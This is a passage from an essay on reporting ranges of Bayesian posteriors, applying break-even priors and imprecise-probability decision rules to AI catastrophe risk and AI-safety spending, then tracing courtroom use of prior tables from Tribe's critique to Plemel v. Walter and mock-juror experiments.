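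David Rohde, another commenter, proposed dividing the outcomes into a few categories and assigning probabilities to those. Owhadi and Scovel agreed that this works if the categories are coarse enough, although the analyst gives up some ability to converge on the exact truth. They also accept in their paper that Bayesian methods are robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite. Their example is a bag of 102 coins, one of which always lands heads. Someone who draws a coin at random and gets ten heads in a row should be 91% sure of having the trick coin, and small errors about the number of coins or the fairness of the others hardly change the answer.

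A table of posteriors for AI catastrophe is closer to the bag of coins than to the brittle examples. It usually has two or three hypotheses, a finding that either occurred or didn't, and likelihoods stated by its author. With the likelihoods fixed at 0.5 and 0.1, raising the prior from 9% to 19% raises the posterior only from 33% to 54%. If the author instead allowed every likelihood that some imaginable model could justify, the posterior could again range from 0 to 1.

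## Decision theory: what a range of posteriors can settle

A decision-maker usually needs to know only whether the probability of an AI catastrophe is high enough to justify some action, and even a range from 0.5% to 83% can sometimes settle that.

### Break-even priors

Suppose a precaution costs 2 units and would prevent a catastrophe that costs 100. On average it pays for itself if the probability of catastrophe is above 2%. Researchers then report the finding with a likelihood ratio of 5. To see which priors justify the precaution, start from the threshold and work backwards. A probability of 2% is odds of 2 to 98, and dividing by 5 gives 0.4 to 98, or about 0.41%. This is the break-even prior. Anyone with a higher prior should take the precaution after learning of the finding, and anyone with a lower one should not. For a threshold $t$ and a likelihood ratio $L$, the break-even prior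 is

$$p^* = \frac{t}{t + L(1-t)}$$

Of the four readers in the earlier table, those with priors of 1%, 10% and 50% should all take the precaution, although their posteriors range from 4.8% to 83%. The reader with a prior of 0.1% should not. Someone unsure of their prior only has to judge whether it is above or below about 1 in 250.

Statisticians call this kind of calculation reverse-Bayes analysis. Held, Matthews and colleagues (2021), in *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis*, trace it to a 1950 book by I. J. Good, whose example was extrasensory perception (ESP). A person guesses a series of random digits and gets all of them right. This is certain if they have perfect ESP and has a probability of $1/10^n$ for $n$ digits if they are guessing, so the likelihood ratio is $10^n$. After 20 correct guesses, anyone whose prior odds for ESP are above 1 in $10^{20}$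 should think it more likely than not. After three, anyone with prior odds below 1 in 1,000 can still reject it. Believers and skeptics then know what prior they have to defend. (They would also have to discuss cheating, which the calculation leaves out.)

The method also works for quantities. Held and colleagues apply it to a combined analysis of seven trials of corticosteroids in hospitalized COVID-19 patients, in which the odds of death were 0.66 times as high with the drugs as without them. By their method, to remain unconvinced, someone would need to have been 95% sure beforehand that the ratio was between about 0.88 and 1.14. A doctor who thought a larger benefit quite possible can't reasonably remain unconvinced by the trials.

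Some statisticians object that working backwards lets people pick whatever prior gives the conclusion they want. This objection is fair when an author adopts that prior, but much weaker when the author publishes the break-even value and lets readers compare it with their own priors.

### Disagreement about the threshold

If every posterior in the range is above the threshold for acting, the decision to act is robust and nobody needs to argue further about the prior. With a threshold of 2%, this holds for priors from 1% to 50%. If the set also includes a prior of 0.1%, the range extends below the threshold, and the decision depends on the prior. People who agree on the posterior can still disagree about the threshold because they value the outcomes differently.

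Slides by the economist Charles Jones (2025) show how large this disagreement can be. Jones considers AI that greatly speeds up economic growth but has a one-time chance of killing everyone, and asks how large a chance people should accept. If each doubling of consumption is worth the same to them, the answer is 33%. If extra consumption loses its value faster than that, the answer is 2% or less, because rich people gain more from extra years of life than from extra consumption. If AI would also halve mortality, even people in the second case should accept about 25%.

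Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gets a much higher figure by counting only the life expectancy of people alive now. Bostrom assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) and 1,400 years if it arrives safely and stops aging. Launching it immediately, with a probability $x$ of killing everyone, increases their life expectancy if

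$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40$$

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit is 33%.

The table converts these limits into break-even priors for someone who has seen the finding with a likelihood ratio of 5. If their prior is higher than the break-even value, they should oppose development.

| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk | Break-even prior |
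|---|---|---|
| Jones, consumption loses value quickly | 2% or less | 0.41% or less |
| Jones, the same but AI halves mortality | 25% | 6.3% |
| Jones, each doubling of consumption worth the same | 33% | 9% |
| Bostrom, 60 years of life after AI | 33% | 9% |
| Bostrom, 1,400 years of life after AI | 97% | 87% |

For any prior between 0.41% and 87%, some of these assumptions favor going ahead and others favor stopping. Evidence about the risk would have to be extremely strong to resolve that disagreement, so a report that varies only the prior can miss the main reason its readers disagree.

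Bostrom's limit is the most contentious because it gives no weight to future generations. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic predicted that people would quote the calculation as an argument for speeding up, even though it assumes away almost all the moral problems. A reply, apparently from Bostrom, said that its author would not endorse this moral stance all things considered, but that it might be part of a more plausible view. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as mostly favoring rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

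### Four rules for a range that straddles the threshold

Suppose a company agrees on its values but not on its prior. It has built an AI system that may be dangerous, and its priors for danger run from 2.2% to 16.7%. A test result with a likelihood ratio of 5 turns these into posteriors from 10% to 50%. The company can release the system, release it to a few customers, or cancel it. The payoffs are invented.

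| Option | Payoff if safe | Payoff if dangerous | Expected payoff at 10% | Expected payoff at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 100 | 0 | 90 | 50 |
| Limited release | 80 | 40 | 76 | 60 |
| Cancel | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

With a single posterior, the company would choose the option with the highest expected payoff, which is full release if the posterior is below 30% and canceling if it is above 30%. With a range of posteriors, it needs a further rule, and four well-known rules give four different answers.

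Under the philosopher Isaac Levi's rule, E-admissibility, an option is acceptable if it is best for at least one probability in the range. Full release and canceling are both acceptable. Limited release is not, because even at 30%, where the other two are each worth 70, it is worth only 68. The rule leaves the company with the two most extreme policies and doesn't help it choose between them.

Peter Walley preferred a more permissive rule called maximality, under which the company rejects an option only if a single other option is better at every probability in the range. Limited release is now acceptable along with the other two options, because it is better than canceling at 10% and better than full release at 50%.

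Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's rule is to choose the option with the highest worst-case expected payoff. The worst cases are 50 for full release, 60 for limited release and 70 for canceling, so the company cancels.

Under minimax regret, the company chooses the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best option, its regret, is smallest. Full release falls short by at most 20 (at 50%), and so does canceling (at 10%). Limited release falls short by 14 at 10% and by 10 at 50%, so its largest regret is 14 and the company chooses it. This choice is odd in that nobody with a single prior would make it. The rule also depends on which alternatives are available. If canceling becomes impossible, the largest regret for full release falls to 10 while limited release's stays at 14, so the company switches to full release.

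Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares several of these rules on six bets about a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. Three bets are E-admissible and four are maximal. The worst-case rule selects a bet that pays 2.35 on heads or tails, which isn't the best bet at any probability in the range. Troffaes does not say which rule is best, but notes that people who use E-admissibility or maximality can rule out more options as their range narrows, whereas the worst-case rule usually gives a single answer even to someone who knows nothing.

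The worst-case rule also has two versions, which can disagree. Giacomini and colleagues distinguish choosing a complete plan before seeing the data from choosing an action afterwards. Unlike the action chosen afterwards, the plan is guaranteed, under fairly general conditions, to have no alternative that is at least as good in every case and better in some, but it is harder to compute.

The company's staff may find it more productive to argue about the prior than about the rules. The break-even posterior of 30% corresponds to a prior of 7.9%. If the staff agree on which side of 7.9% their prior falls, all four rules give the same answer except close to the boundary. If they can't agree, choosing a rule means choosing how cautious to be.

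### Elga's two bets

Some philosophers think a rational person should never be in the company's position. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that perfect rationality requires a single exact probability for every claim, even when the evidence is vague. In Elga's example, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It seems natural to give the probability that toothpaste comes next as a range, perhaps 10% to 80%, rather than an exact figure such as 54%.

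Suppose your probability for some claim ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, and you care only about money. Someone tells you about two bets, then offers them to you one straight after the other. Bet A loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Bet A's expected value ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and Bet B's from −$7.50 to $10. E-admissibility and maximality let you refuse each bet, but if you refuse both, you miss out on the $5 you were certain to gain by accepting both.

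Elga considers several ways to forbid refusing both bets. You could bet as if your probability were the midpoint, 45%, but evidence too vague to justify an exact probability also seems too vague to justify exact betting odds. You could narrow your range to 60% to 80% after refusing A, but then you would be changing your mind about the claim without new evidence. You could also adopt a plan that commits you to B if you refuse A, or judge the two choices as a sequence. Elga replies that B has exactly the same consequences for someone who has refused A as for someone who was never offered it. If they care only about money, rationality can't require them to choose differently.

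In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga conceded that the worst-case rule escapes this argument, a point Sahlin and Weirich had made in *Unsharp sharpness*. If you follow the rule and look ahead, you see that after accepting A you will also accept B, because the pair guarantees $5 and A alone could have a negative expected value. If you refuse A, you will also refuse B and end up with nothing, so you accept A.

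Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that people with unsharp probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), they also defend rules that merely permit refusing both bets. The article adds that Elga's argument, if it worked, would also show that any two goods are comparable, which seems too strong. The dispute continues in a July 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, which uses Elga's conclusion to reject the argument that altruists have no impartial reason to prefer any action to another.

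Even if Elga is right, a table of priors is useful. His argument is about one person's beliefs, and he says explicitly that two rational people may have different sharp probabilities on the same evidence. Readers with different priors can each use their own row. The argument is more of a problem for an agency that adopts the whole set of priors as its official view and makes decisions one at a time. It could reject two safety measures one after the other, each for a defensible reason, when adopting both was certain to help. Such an agency should consider related decisions together.

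### Dilation

Another objection to sets of probabilities is based on dilation, in which a range widens whichever way the evidence turns out. The encyclopedia describes a puzzle by the philosopher Roger White. In it, you know nothing about some claim, but a friend knows whether it is true. The friend writes the claim on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. The friend paints over the heads and tails designs so that you can't tell which side is heads, then flips the coin. It lands with the claim facing up.

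Before the flip, your probability of heads was exactly 50%. Now the coin shows heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false, so your probability of heads must equal your probability for the claim, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If the denial had landed face up, your range for heads would also have been 0 to 1. White finds this absurd, because if you know that you will have the range 0 to 1 tomorrow whatever happens, you should apparently have it today.

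James Joyce's reply treats the set of probabilities as a committee whose members each have a single prior. A member who gives the claim a 90% probability will give heads 90% if the claim lands face up and 10% if the denial does. The two results are equally likely, so the average is 50%, as it should be. Every member responds correctly to evidence they consider relevant. The committee's range is the same after either result, but a member who is at 90% after one result would be at 10% after the other.

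I think this reply works only for people who keep track of each prior in the set. A report that gives just the lowest and highest posteriors would show "0 to 1" in both cases, and readers would conclude that they had learned nothing from the coin. A table with one row for each prior would show how the two cases differ.

Joyce's reply leaves the worst-case rule with a practical difficulty. Suppose you can bet on heads, winning $11 or losing $10. Before you look at the coin, the bet is worth 50 cents. After you look, its worst-case value is −$10 whichever side is up, so you decline it. Someone who follows the worst-case rule would therefore pay up to 50 cents not to see the coin. Good proved in 1967 that this can't happen with a single prior, because free information never makes the expected result of a decision worse. Elga's errata list this willingness to pay for ignorance as a drawback of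 the worst-case rule. Bradley, whose thesis defends sets of probabilities against the dilation objection, still concludes that decisions under such severe uncertainty are inevitably difficult.

### Readers who decide for themselves

Most of these difficulties arise when one person has to act on the whole set. Someone writing a report is often in an easier position, because the readers will act and each of them has their own prior. In 1963 the economist Clifford Hildreth described statisticians in this position, who report to "remote clients" whose priors and aims they don't know.

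Isaiah Andrews and Jesse Shapiro formalized this in *A Model of Scientific Communication* (2021). Suppose everyone agrees that a treatment can't do harm, but by chance a trial gives a negative estimate of its benefit. An analyst who has to supply the best single estimate should replace the negative number with zero, but one writing for readers with different priors should publish it, because a very negative result is stronger evidence for a small benefit than a slightly negative one is. Readers can make the correction themselves.

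By the same reasoning, a report on AI risk shouldn't give a recommendation based on its author's prior and values in place of the evidence. Readers can calculate their own posterior and compare it with their own threshold if the report gives the likelihood ratio, or the likelihood of the evidence in each future when "no catastrophe" covers several.

### Which evidence is worth buying

Evidence has practical value only if it could change somebody's decision. In the earlier example, a precaution costs 2 and prevents a loss of 100. The four readers have already updated on the first finding, and someone now offers them a further independent test that is right five times out of six, so an alarming result has a likelihood ratio of 5 and a reassuring one 1/5.

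| Original prior | Probability now | Decision without the test | Result that would change it | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | No precaution | Alarming | 0.08 |
| 1% | 4.8% | Precaution | Reassuring | 0.80 |
| 10% | 36% | Precaution | None | 0 |
| 50% | 83% | Precaution | None | 0 |

For the reader who started at 1%, a reassuring result has a probability of about 80% and would lower their probability of catastrophe back to 1%. They would then skip the precaution, saving 2 units at an expected loss of 1, for a net gain of 1. An 80% chance of that gain makes the test worth about 0.8 units to them. The readers who started at 10% and 50% would learn something from the test but would take the precaution whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing to them.

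The test is therefore worth most to people near the threshold, and very little to the people who disagree most about the probability. A sensitivity table can show a funder this before they pay for research. In this case, a reassuring result would need a likelihood ratio of about 1 in 27 to change the mind of the reader who started at 10%, and about 1 in 245 for the reader who started at 50%. If no affordable test is that strong, the funder might do better to look for a cheaper precaution.

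One of the models in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes safety tests. The decision-maker doesn't know how dangerous a new system is and gives equal weight to seven possible risks between 1% and 99%. Safety work gradually reduces the risk, and each time the risk falls by another fifth, a test gives some information about how much is left. Across eight scenarios, the tests increase expected utility by between 0.06% and 3.6%. In one scenario, they delay the average launch by a year and a half and reduce the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, they bring the average launch forward by two years, and the risk at launch rises slightly.

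The table of waiting times for this model has a column for each of the seven true risks. The decision-maker has the same prior in every column, with an average risk of 50%, so the table doesn't show how waiting times depend on the prior. Someone who starts out thinking the risk is about 5% can't tell from it what the tests would be worth to them.

### Spending and timing decisions for AI

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, tabulates how much to spend at different assumed levels of risk. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. Jones combines this value with assumptions about how effectively spending reduces the risk. In the baseline case, spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable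 part. The risk occurs once, after ten years, and the calculation gives no weight to future generations.

| Risk of extinction without spending | Best spending, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 15.8% |
| 2% | 23.2% |

For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a mortality risk of roughly 0.3% from COVID-19.

The three risks in the table differ by a factor of only four, far less than the published estimates do, so a skeptic learns more from Jones's condition for spending nothing. Under the baseline assumptions, the break-even risk, below which the first dollar spent costs more than it is worth, is about 0.24% (or 0.33% by Jones's rougher approximation). The best share of GDP to spend rises quickly above that level. People whose estimates differ by a factor of ten can therefore agree that some spending is justified, as long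 as all their estimates are above 0.24%.

They also have to agree that the money would help. If spending could remove only 20% of a 1% risk, the best share would fall from 15.8% to 5.9%, a bigger drop than halving the risk would cause. If it could remove only 10%, the best share would be zero.

Jones then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, solving the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random. With risks spread evenly between 0% and 2%, the best share averages 8.1% and is zero in a third of the runs. Raising the upper limit for the risk to 10% raises the average to 20.7%. Each run finds the best spending for a government that knows the risk, so these averages aren't advice for a government that doesn't. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0% or 2%, with everything else at the baseline. The best shares for those two risks are 0% and 23.2%, which average 11.6%. But a government that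 can't tell which risk it faces should spend 15.8%, the best share for the average risk of 1%, because expected utility in the model depends on the risk only through its average.

Bostrom's paper does something similar for the date of launching superintelligence. The question is how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk and people go on dying of other causes. These are some of the best waiting times when future years of life count as much as present ones:

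| Yearly reduction in risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

If safety research halves the risk every year, an optimist who puts the initial risk at 20% and a pessimist who puts it at 95% disagree by only about two years, because the risk soon becomes small for both. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, they are almost 15 years apart. The pace of safety research therefore determines how much the dispute over the initial risk matters.

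The discount rate can matter even more. At an initial risk of 50% and with no progress in safety research, valuing each future year of life 3% less than the one before changes the best policy from launching now to never launching, although the evidence and the prior stay the same. With progress of 0.1% a year, the best policy changes from launching now to waiting 142 years.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

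All these calculations need a starting probability. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can justify one. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from past accidents, and astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids using physics, but there are no past cases similar enough to human extinction by AI and no comparable theory of AI development. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgment. In a 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, and the median expert forecaster put it at 0.38%. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

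Governments can't rely on track records either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. With a standard scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show that the first is better. A forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million could therefore have an excellent record. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that governments can't legitimately restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Restricting the open release of AI models, for example, harms the people who would use them.

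Publishing a range of posteriors partly addresses this, because an official who does so doesn't have to pretend that 3% is right and 0.38% is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor end by recommending policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and helpful even if the risk is negligible. These policies have a threshold of zero or less, so they are justified for every prior. A commenter on their essay asked whether policies should also be helpful if the risk is high, and it seems they should. If the decision to restrict AI development depends on the prior, choosing not to restrict it is no more robust than restricting it.

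For costly policies, the range mostly shows where people disagree. With a threshold of 2% and a likelihood ratio of 5, an official has to defend a prior above 0.41%, which is easier than defending 10%. But someone who thinks the risk is one in a million has a prior about 4,000 times below the break-even value. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no evidence or track record can distinguish 1% from one in a million, the official cannot show that this person is unreasonable. Leaving such low priors out of the set would make the policy look robust, but the official would have to justify the omission.

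## Court cases and experiments: how readers use a table of priors

For more than fifty years, lawyers have argued about tables of priors for jurors, who must combine an expert's statistic with testimony that nobody has put into numbers.

### Finkelstein and Fairley's chart

In 1968 the California Supreme Court overturned a robbery conviction that relied on a faulty probability calculation. Witnesses had described a blond woman with a ponytail and a bearded man in a partly yellow car. The prosecutor assumed a frequency for each feature, multiplied them, and told the jury there was one chance in 12 million that the matching defendants were innocent. Among other errors, the prosecutor confused the frequency of a match with the probability of innocence. At that frequency, about two couples in 24 million would match, and on that evidence alone either could be guilty.

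Two years later the lawyer Michael Finkelstein and the statistician William Fairley proposed a way to present such evidence properly. Tribe (1971) describes their invented example in *Trial by Mathematics*. Police find a woman's body in a ditch. Her boyfriend quarreled violently with her the night before, and the knife that killed her has a palm print like his. One person in 1,000 has such a print. Finkelstein and Fairley assumed that the boyfriend would certainly have left such a print if he used the knife to kill her, and that otherwise it would be there only by coincidence. The likelihood ratio is then 1,000.

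Each juror would first settle on a prior from the other evidence. An expert would then show the jury a chart of posteriors for many priors, and each juror would look up the posterior for their own prior. The first three columns of results below come from Finkelstein and Fairley's chart, and the last applies a correction by Tribe.

| Prior | 1 person in 2 has such a print | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000, corrected |
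|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 9% | 91% | 8% |
| 25% | 40% | 77% | 99.7% | 75% |
| 75% | 86% | 97% | over 99.9% | 96% |

Finkelstein and Fairley expected the chart to make jurors more confident of guilt. According to *Do Jurors Give Appropriate Weight to Forensic Identification Evidence?*, they cited evidence that people change their minds too little when they receive statistical information. Most people in their informal survey would also have reached a higher probability with the chart than without it. They wrote that the result might surprise a juror but would be "no more than the evidence deserves".

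### Tribe's objections

Laurence Tribe, then an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, thought the chart greatly overstated what the evidence deserved. A killer might wear gloves or wipe the knife. More importantly, someone else might have planted the boyfriend's knife to frame him. Tribe supposed that there was a 10% chance of a guilty man leaving no matching print and a 10% chance of an innocent one being framed. The likelihood ratio falls from 1,000 to

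$$\frac{0.9}{0.001 + 0.1} \approx 9$$

and a juror with a prior of 25% ends up at 75% instead of 99.7%. The 75% is the only figure in the last column that Tribe calculated, but the same formula gives the other two. The column is close to the one for a print that one person in ten has. A rarer print would hardly help. Even if nobody else in the world had it, the likelihood ratio would still be only 9, because the chance of a frame-up doesn't depend on how rare the print is.

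The original chart makes the prior look fairly unimportant, since priors from 1% to 75% all give posteriors above 90%. After the correction, the same priors give posteriors from 8% to 96%. If jurors convict when the posterior reaches 95%, a figure Tribe uses for illustration, the break-even prior (the lowest at which they convict) rises from about 2% to 68%.

A similar problem arose when investigators matched blood at a crime scene to O. J. Simpson. DNA-View's *Assumptions in the "probability of paternity"* (1997) gives the match a likelihood ratio of 200 if the alternative is that the blood came from someone else. The defense proposed a different alternative, that a detective had planted Simpson's blood. Planted blood would match just as certainly, so the ratio falls to 1. The prosecution could still have argued that planting was very improbable to begin with but, according to DNA-View,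 never seriously tried.

Tribe also doubted that jurors could supply a meaningful prior. One juror might say 50% out of ignorance, and another because the investigation had narrowed the suspects to two. Jurors might also count the print twice, because the police may have charged this man partly because his print matched. They also can't always update on each piece of evidence as if it were independent of the rest. Suppose a robbery took 15 minutes, some time between 3:00 and 3:30, and a witness saw the defendant half a mile away at 3:10. A second sighting there at 3:20 may look like further evidence of guilt, but the two sightings together prove he is innocent.

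Some of Tribe's objections would apply even if the numbers were perfect. Jurors who have to state a probability of guilt before hearing the defense can hardly also presume innocence. A jury that convicts at 95% openly accepts a one-in-twenty chance of punishing an innocent person. Tribe thought trials should express respect for the accused as well as find the truth, and that stating such numbers explicitly would damage them. These objections have less force for a report on AI risk, which has no defendant, but such a report has the same problem with the likelihood ratio.

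Finkelstein and Fairley published several replies. Tillers (2011), in *Notes for a Talk in Florence*, singles out one by Fairley and the statistician Mosteller, who argued that the ordinary rules for dependent events can handle the uncertainties and overlaps Tribe described in the evidence. They are right, and Tribe gives the necessary formula himself. He objected that jurors would have to estimate several more quantities without evidence, and that only a mathematician could follow the calculation.

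*Laurence Tribe* (2012), a later reply on the blog Maths on Trial, is closer to robust Bayesian analysis. It proposes entering a wide range of priors and using Bayes' rule in court only if the results are similar. The post says Finkelstein and Fairley's example passes this test. However, a posterior of 91% leaves one chance in eleven that the defendant is innocent, which many jurors would consider a reasonable doubt. The post also accepts that leaving the possibility of a frame-up out of the model is a real risk, and suggests testing a fuller model before the trial. With Tribe's two numbers in the model, the example clearly fails the test.

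Tillers writes that most American legal scholars at the time thought Tribe had won. Richard Lempert revived interest in Bayes' rule in 1975 by suggesting that judges and scholars could use it to examine their own reasoning, even if jurors shouldn't. Tribe had left room for this, and was also tentatively willing to let defendants introduce statistics about trace evidence. The defense did something similar in the English case of Adams. The defendant's DNA matched, but the victim had said he was much too old to be her attacker, and his girlfriend gave him an alibi. According to Nautilus' *The Odds of Innocence*, the defense called the statistician Peter Donnelly to explain how jurors could weigh all this with Bayes' rule. The Court of Appeal later disapproved of the method.

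### Plemel v. Walter

Paternity cases suit a table of priors better because nobody is accused of a crime and the question is usually just whether this man is the father. In *Plemel v. Walter* (1987), the Oregon Supreme Court considered many of Tribe's criticisms inapplicable for this reason and required experts to provide such a table on request.

Dena Plemel said she had slept with Brent Walter once, on September 11, 1982. Walter said it was in mid-August, which would have been too early for him to be the father. Blood tests didn't rule him out, and the laboratory's director testified that his "paternity index" was 178. This index is a likelihood ratio that compares how probable the child's blood types are if Walter is the father with how probable they are if the father is a random man. For example, the child must have inherited a B gene from its father. Walter had a 50% chance of passing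 one on, and a random man about 6.6%, which gives a ratio of 7.6. Multiplying the ratios for all 19 blood systems gives 178.

The director also told the jury that Walter's "chance of paternity" was 99.4%. This is 178 divided by 179, the posterior for someone with a prior of 50%, but nobody had explained that to the jurors. They found against Walter by nine votes to three. The Supreme Court pointed out that the figure would have been 99.4% even if Walter were sterile. It also compared the index to owning 178 of the 100,000 tickets in a raffle, which makes the owner 178 times as likely to win as someone with one ticket but still almost certain to lose.

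| Prior from the other evidence | Probability that Walter is the father |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 15% |
| 1% | 64% |
| 10% | 95% |
| 50% | 99.4% |
| 90% | 99.9% |
| 100% | 100% |

The court ordered a new trial and set three conditions for such testimony. An expert who gives the index must explain that it only compares the man with a randomly selected man and is not the probability that he is the father. If the other side objects, the expert may not present any single figure as "the" probability of paternity, or call paternity "extremely likely" or "practically proven". If asked, the expert must also calculate the probability of paternity from more than one prior, and the court specified priors from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. If the expert doesn't comply, the judge should tell the jury to ignore the index.

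The court reasoned that an expert on blood is no better placed than the jury to judge the rest of the evidence. Some studies suggested that 60% to 70% of paternity accusations were correct, so a prior of 50% might even favor the accused man. But the court held that it would be unfair to apply an average from other cases when the purpose of the trial was to find out whether this accusation was correct.

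The choice of priors makes the required table less useful than it looks. With an index of 178, the posterior jumps from 0% in the first row, where the prior is 0%, to 95% in the second, where the prior is 10%, and changes very little after that. If the jury only has to decide whether paternity is more likely than not, as is usual in civil cases, the break-even prior is about 0.6%, which is between the first two rows. A juror who mostly believed Walter's dates might well have a prior in that range. Experts could add other priors only with the trial judge's permission.

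*Plemel as a Primer on Proving Paternity* (Kaye, 1988) ranks the court's analysis above those in other recent cases and recommends it as a guide. Kaye was not neutral, because the court had taken the third condition from proposals that he and Ira Ellman made in 1979. Two California laboratories were already reporting results for priors from 10% to 90%, so the court expected the extra work to be minor.

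Callen (1982), in *Notes on a Grand Illusion*, criticized Kaye's earlier idea of showing jurors a "modest chart" as little more than telling them to use Bayes' rule if they feel like it. One of Callen's lesser objections was that nobody knows how good a juror's prior is. A juror who says 75% and turns out to be wrong may still have given a good estimate, since good 75% estimates are wrong a quarter of the time. The court would have to test the juror on many cases to find out, which it can't do. A table doesn't solve this problem, but it lets jurors see whether an error in their prior would matter.

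Modern DNA tests have made the prior less important in most paternity cases. In an example from DNA-View, the likelihood ratio is 100,000, so even a prior of 1 in 500 gives a posterior of 99.5%. The choice of alternative father can matter more, because a man's brother shares much of his DNA and could produce a similar result. A laboratory that compares the man only with unrelated men assumes that the father isn't one of his relatives, and varying the prior doesn't test that assumption.

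Both problems occurred in a Nevada rape prosecution that began in 1994. *The Interpretation of DNA Evidence* (Kaye, 2016) describes how the analyst treated the rarity of a DNA profile as if it gave the probability that the defendant was the source, and also underestimated the chance that one of his brothers would match. The US Supreme Court acknowledged both inaccuracies in 2010 but let the conviction stand.

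### Experiments with mock jurors

Tribe feared numbers would overwhelm jurors, while Finkelstein and Fairley thought jurors would give them too little weight. Early experiments mostly supported Finkelstein and Fairley. Goodman's *Probabilistic Scientific Evidence* (1986) tested 233 psychology students and then 223 mock jurors. Participants gave the statistics too little weight, and the results did not support judges' fear that such evidence has undue influence.

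Faigman and Baglioni (1988), in *Bayes' Theorem in the Trial Process*, tested how 180 continuing-education students used a statistic and an expert's Bayesian explanation of it. The students gave the statistic less weight than Bayes' rule requires, which supports Finkelstein and Fairley's diagnosis. They also largely ignored the explanation, which counts against Finkelstein and Fairley's solution.

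People don't always err in the same direction, however. A prosecutor may argue that if one person in 1,000 has the print, the chance that the defendant is innocent is also one in 1,000, which tacitly assumes a prior of 50%. A defense lawyer may reply that in a city of 100,000 suspects a hundred people have the print, so the match is almost worthless as evidence. That reply ignores the other 99,900 people, whom the print rules out. Thompson and Schumann (1987) found that most of their subjects failed to see the error in at least one of the two fallacious arguments they tested. So even when the average answer is close to correct, many people's answers could be far too high or far too low.

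In *Jurors' Use of Probabilistic Evidence*, Smith, Penrod and colleagues (1996) ran a more realistic experiment. They showed 189 people one of 16 videotapes of a condensed trial and asked for their judgments after each of four witnesses and again at the end. The tapes varied seven features, including the strength of the other evidence, the strength of the statistics, the two fallacies, and whether jurors received instruction in Bayes' rule. Covering every combination of seven features with two versions each would take 128 tapes. The 16 tapes are enough to estimate the average effect of the instruction, but too few to separate all the interactions between pairs of features.

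These interactions matter because a table of priors may help in some cases and not others. Hall and Wiebers (2001), in *Effectiveness of Bayesian Instructions as a Function of Trial Valence*, concluded that jurors need Bayesian instructions when the probabilistic evidence is low or medium. This is plausible, since a very large likelihood ratio leads most readers to the same conclusion whether or not they can do the arithmetic. But Kaye and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments in *Statistics in the Jury Box* (2007) and found that mock jurors, students and even legal professionals generally misjudged the significance of a DNA match.

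The slides *Presenting Forensic Data* give the clearest numbers for a chart. They compare several ways of telling mock jurors about the same forensic match.

| What the mock jurors received | Average probability of guilt | Share who would convict |
|---|---|---|
| No forensic evidence | 36% | 3% |
| A match, without statistics | 60% | 24% |
| A match and its frequency | 48% | 28% |
| A likelihood ratio and a chart | 64% | 31% |
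| Answer from Bayes' rule | 88% | |

The group with the chart gave an average probability 16 percentage points higher than the group with the frequency, and closer to the answer from Bayes' rule. But its average was only four points higher than that of the group told about the match without any statistics. The conviction rate was three points higher with the chart than with the frequency, and an experiment would need more than 1,800 people in each group to distinguish a difference that small from chance. The people who saw the chart also received a likelihood ratio, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the chart.

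People's probability judgments can change without changing their verdicts. Someone who convicts only above a 95% probability of guilt will acquit at both 48% and 64%. Researchers who measure only verdicts can therefore miss a real improvement in understanding, but they can exaggerate a chart's practical effect if they measure only probabilities.

The answer from Bayes' rule is also open to some doubt. Going from 36% to 88% takes a likelihood ratio of about 13, while the group with the chart behaved roughly as if the ratio were 3. They may have misunderstood the chart, or thought that the laboratory could have made a mistake or that somebody could have planted the evidence. In Tribe's example, a juror who went from 25% to 75% would be exactly right by Tribe's calculation, but would seem to give the palm print far too little weight by Finkelstein and Fairley's.

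### Ranges and single numbers

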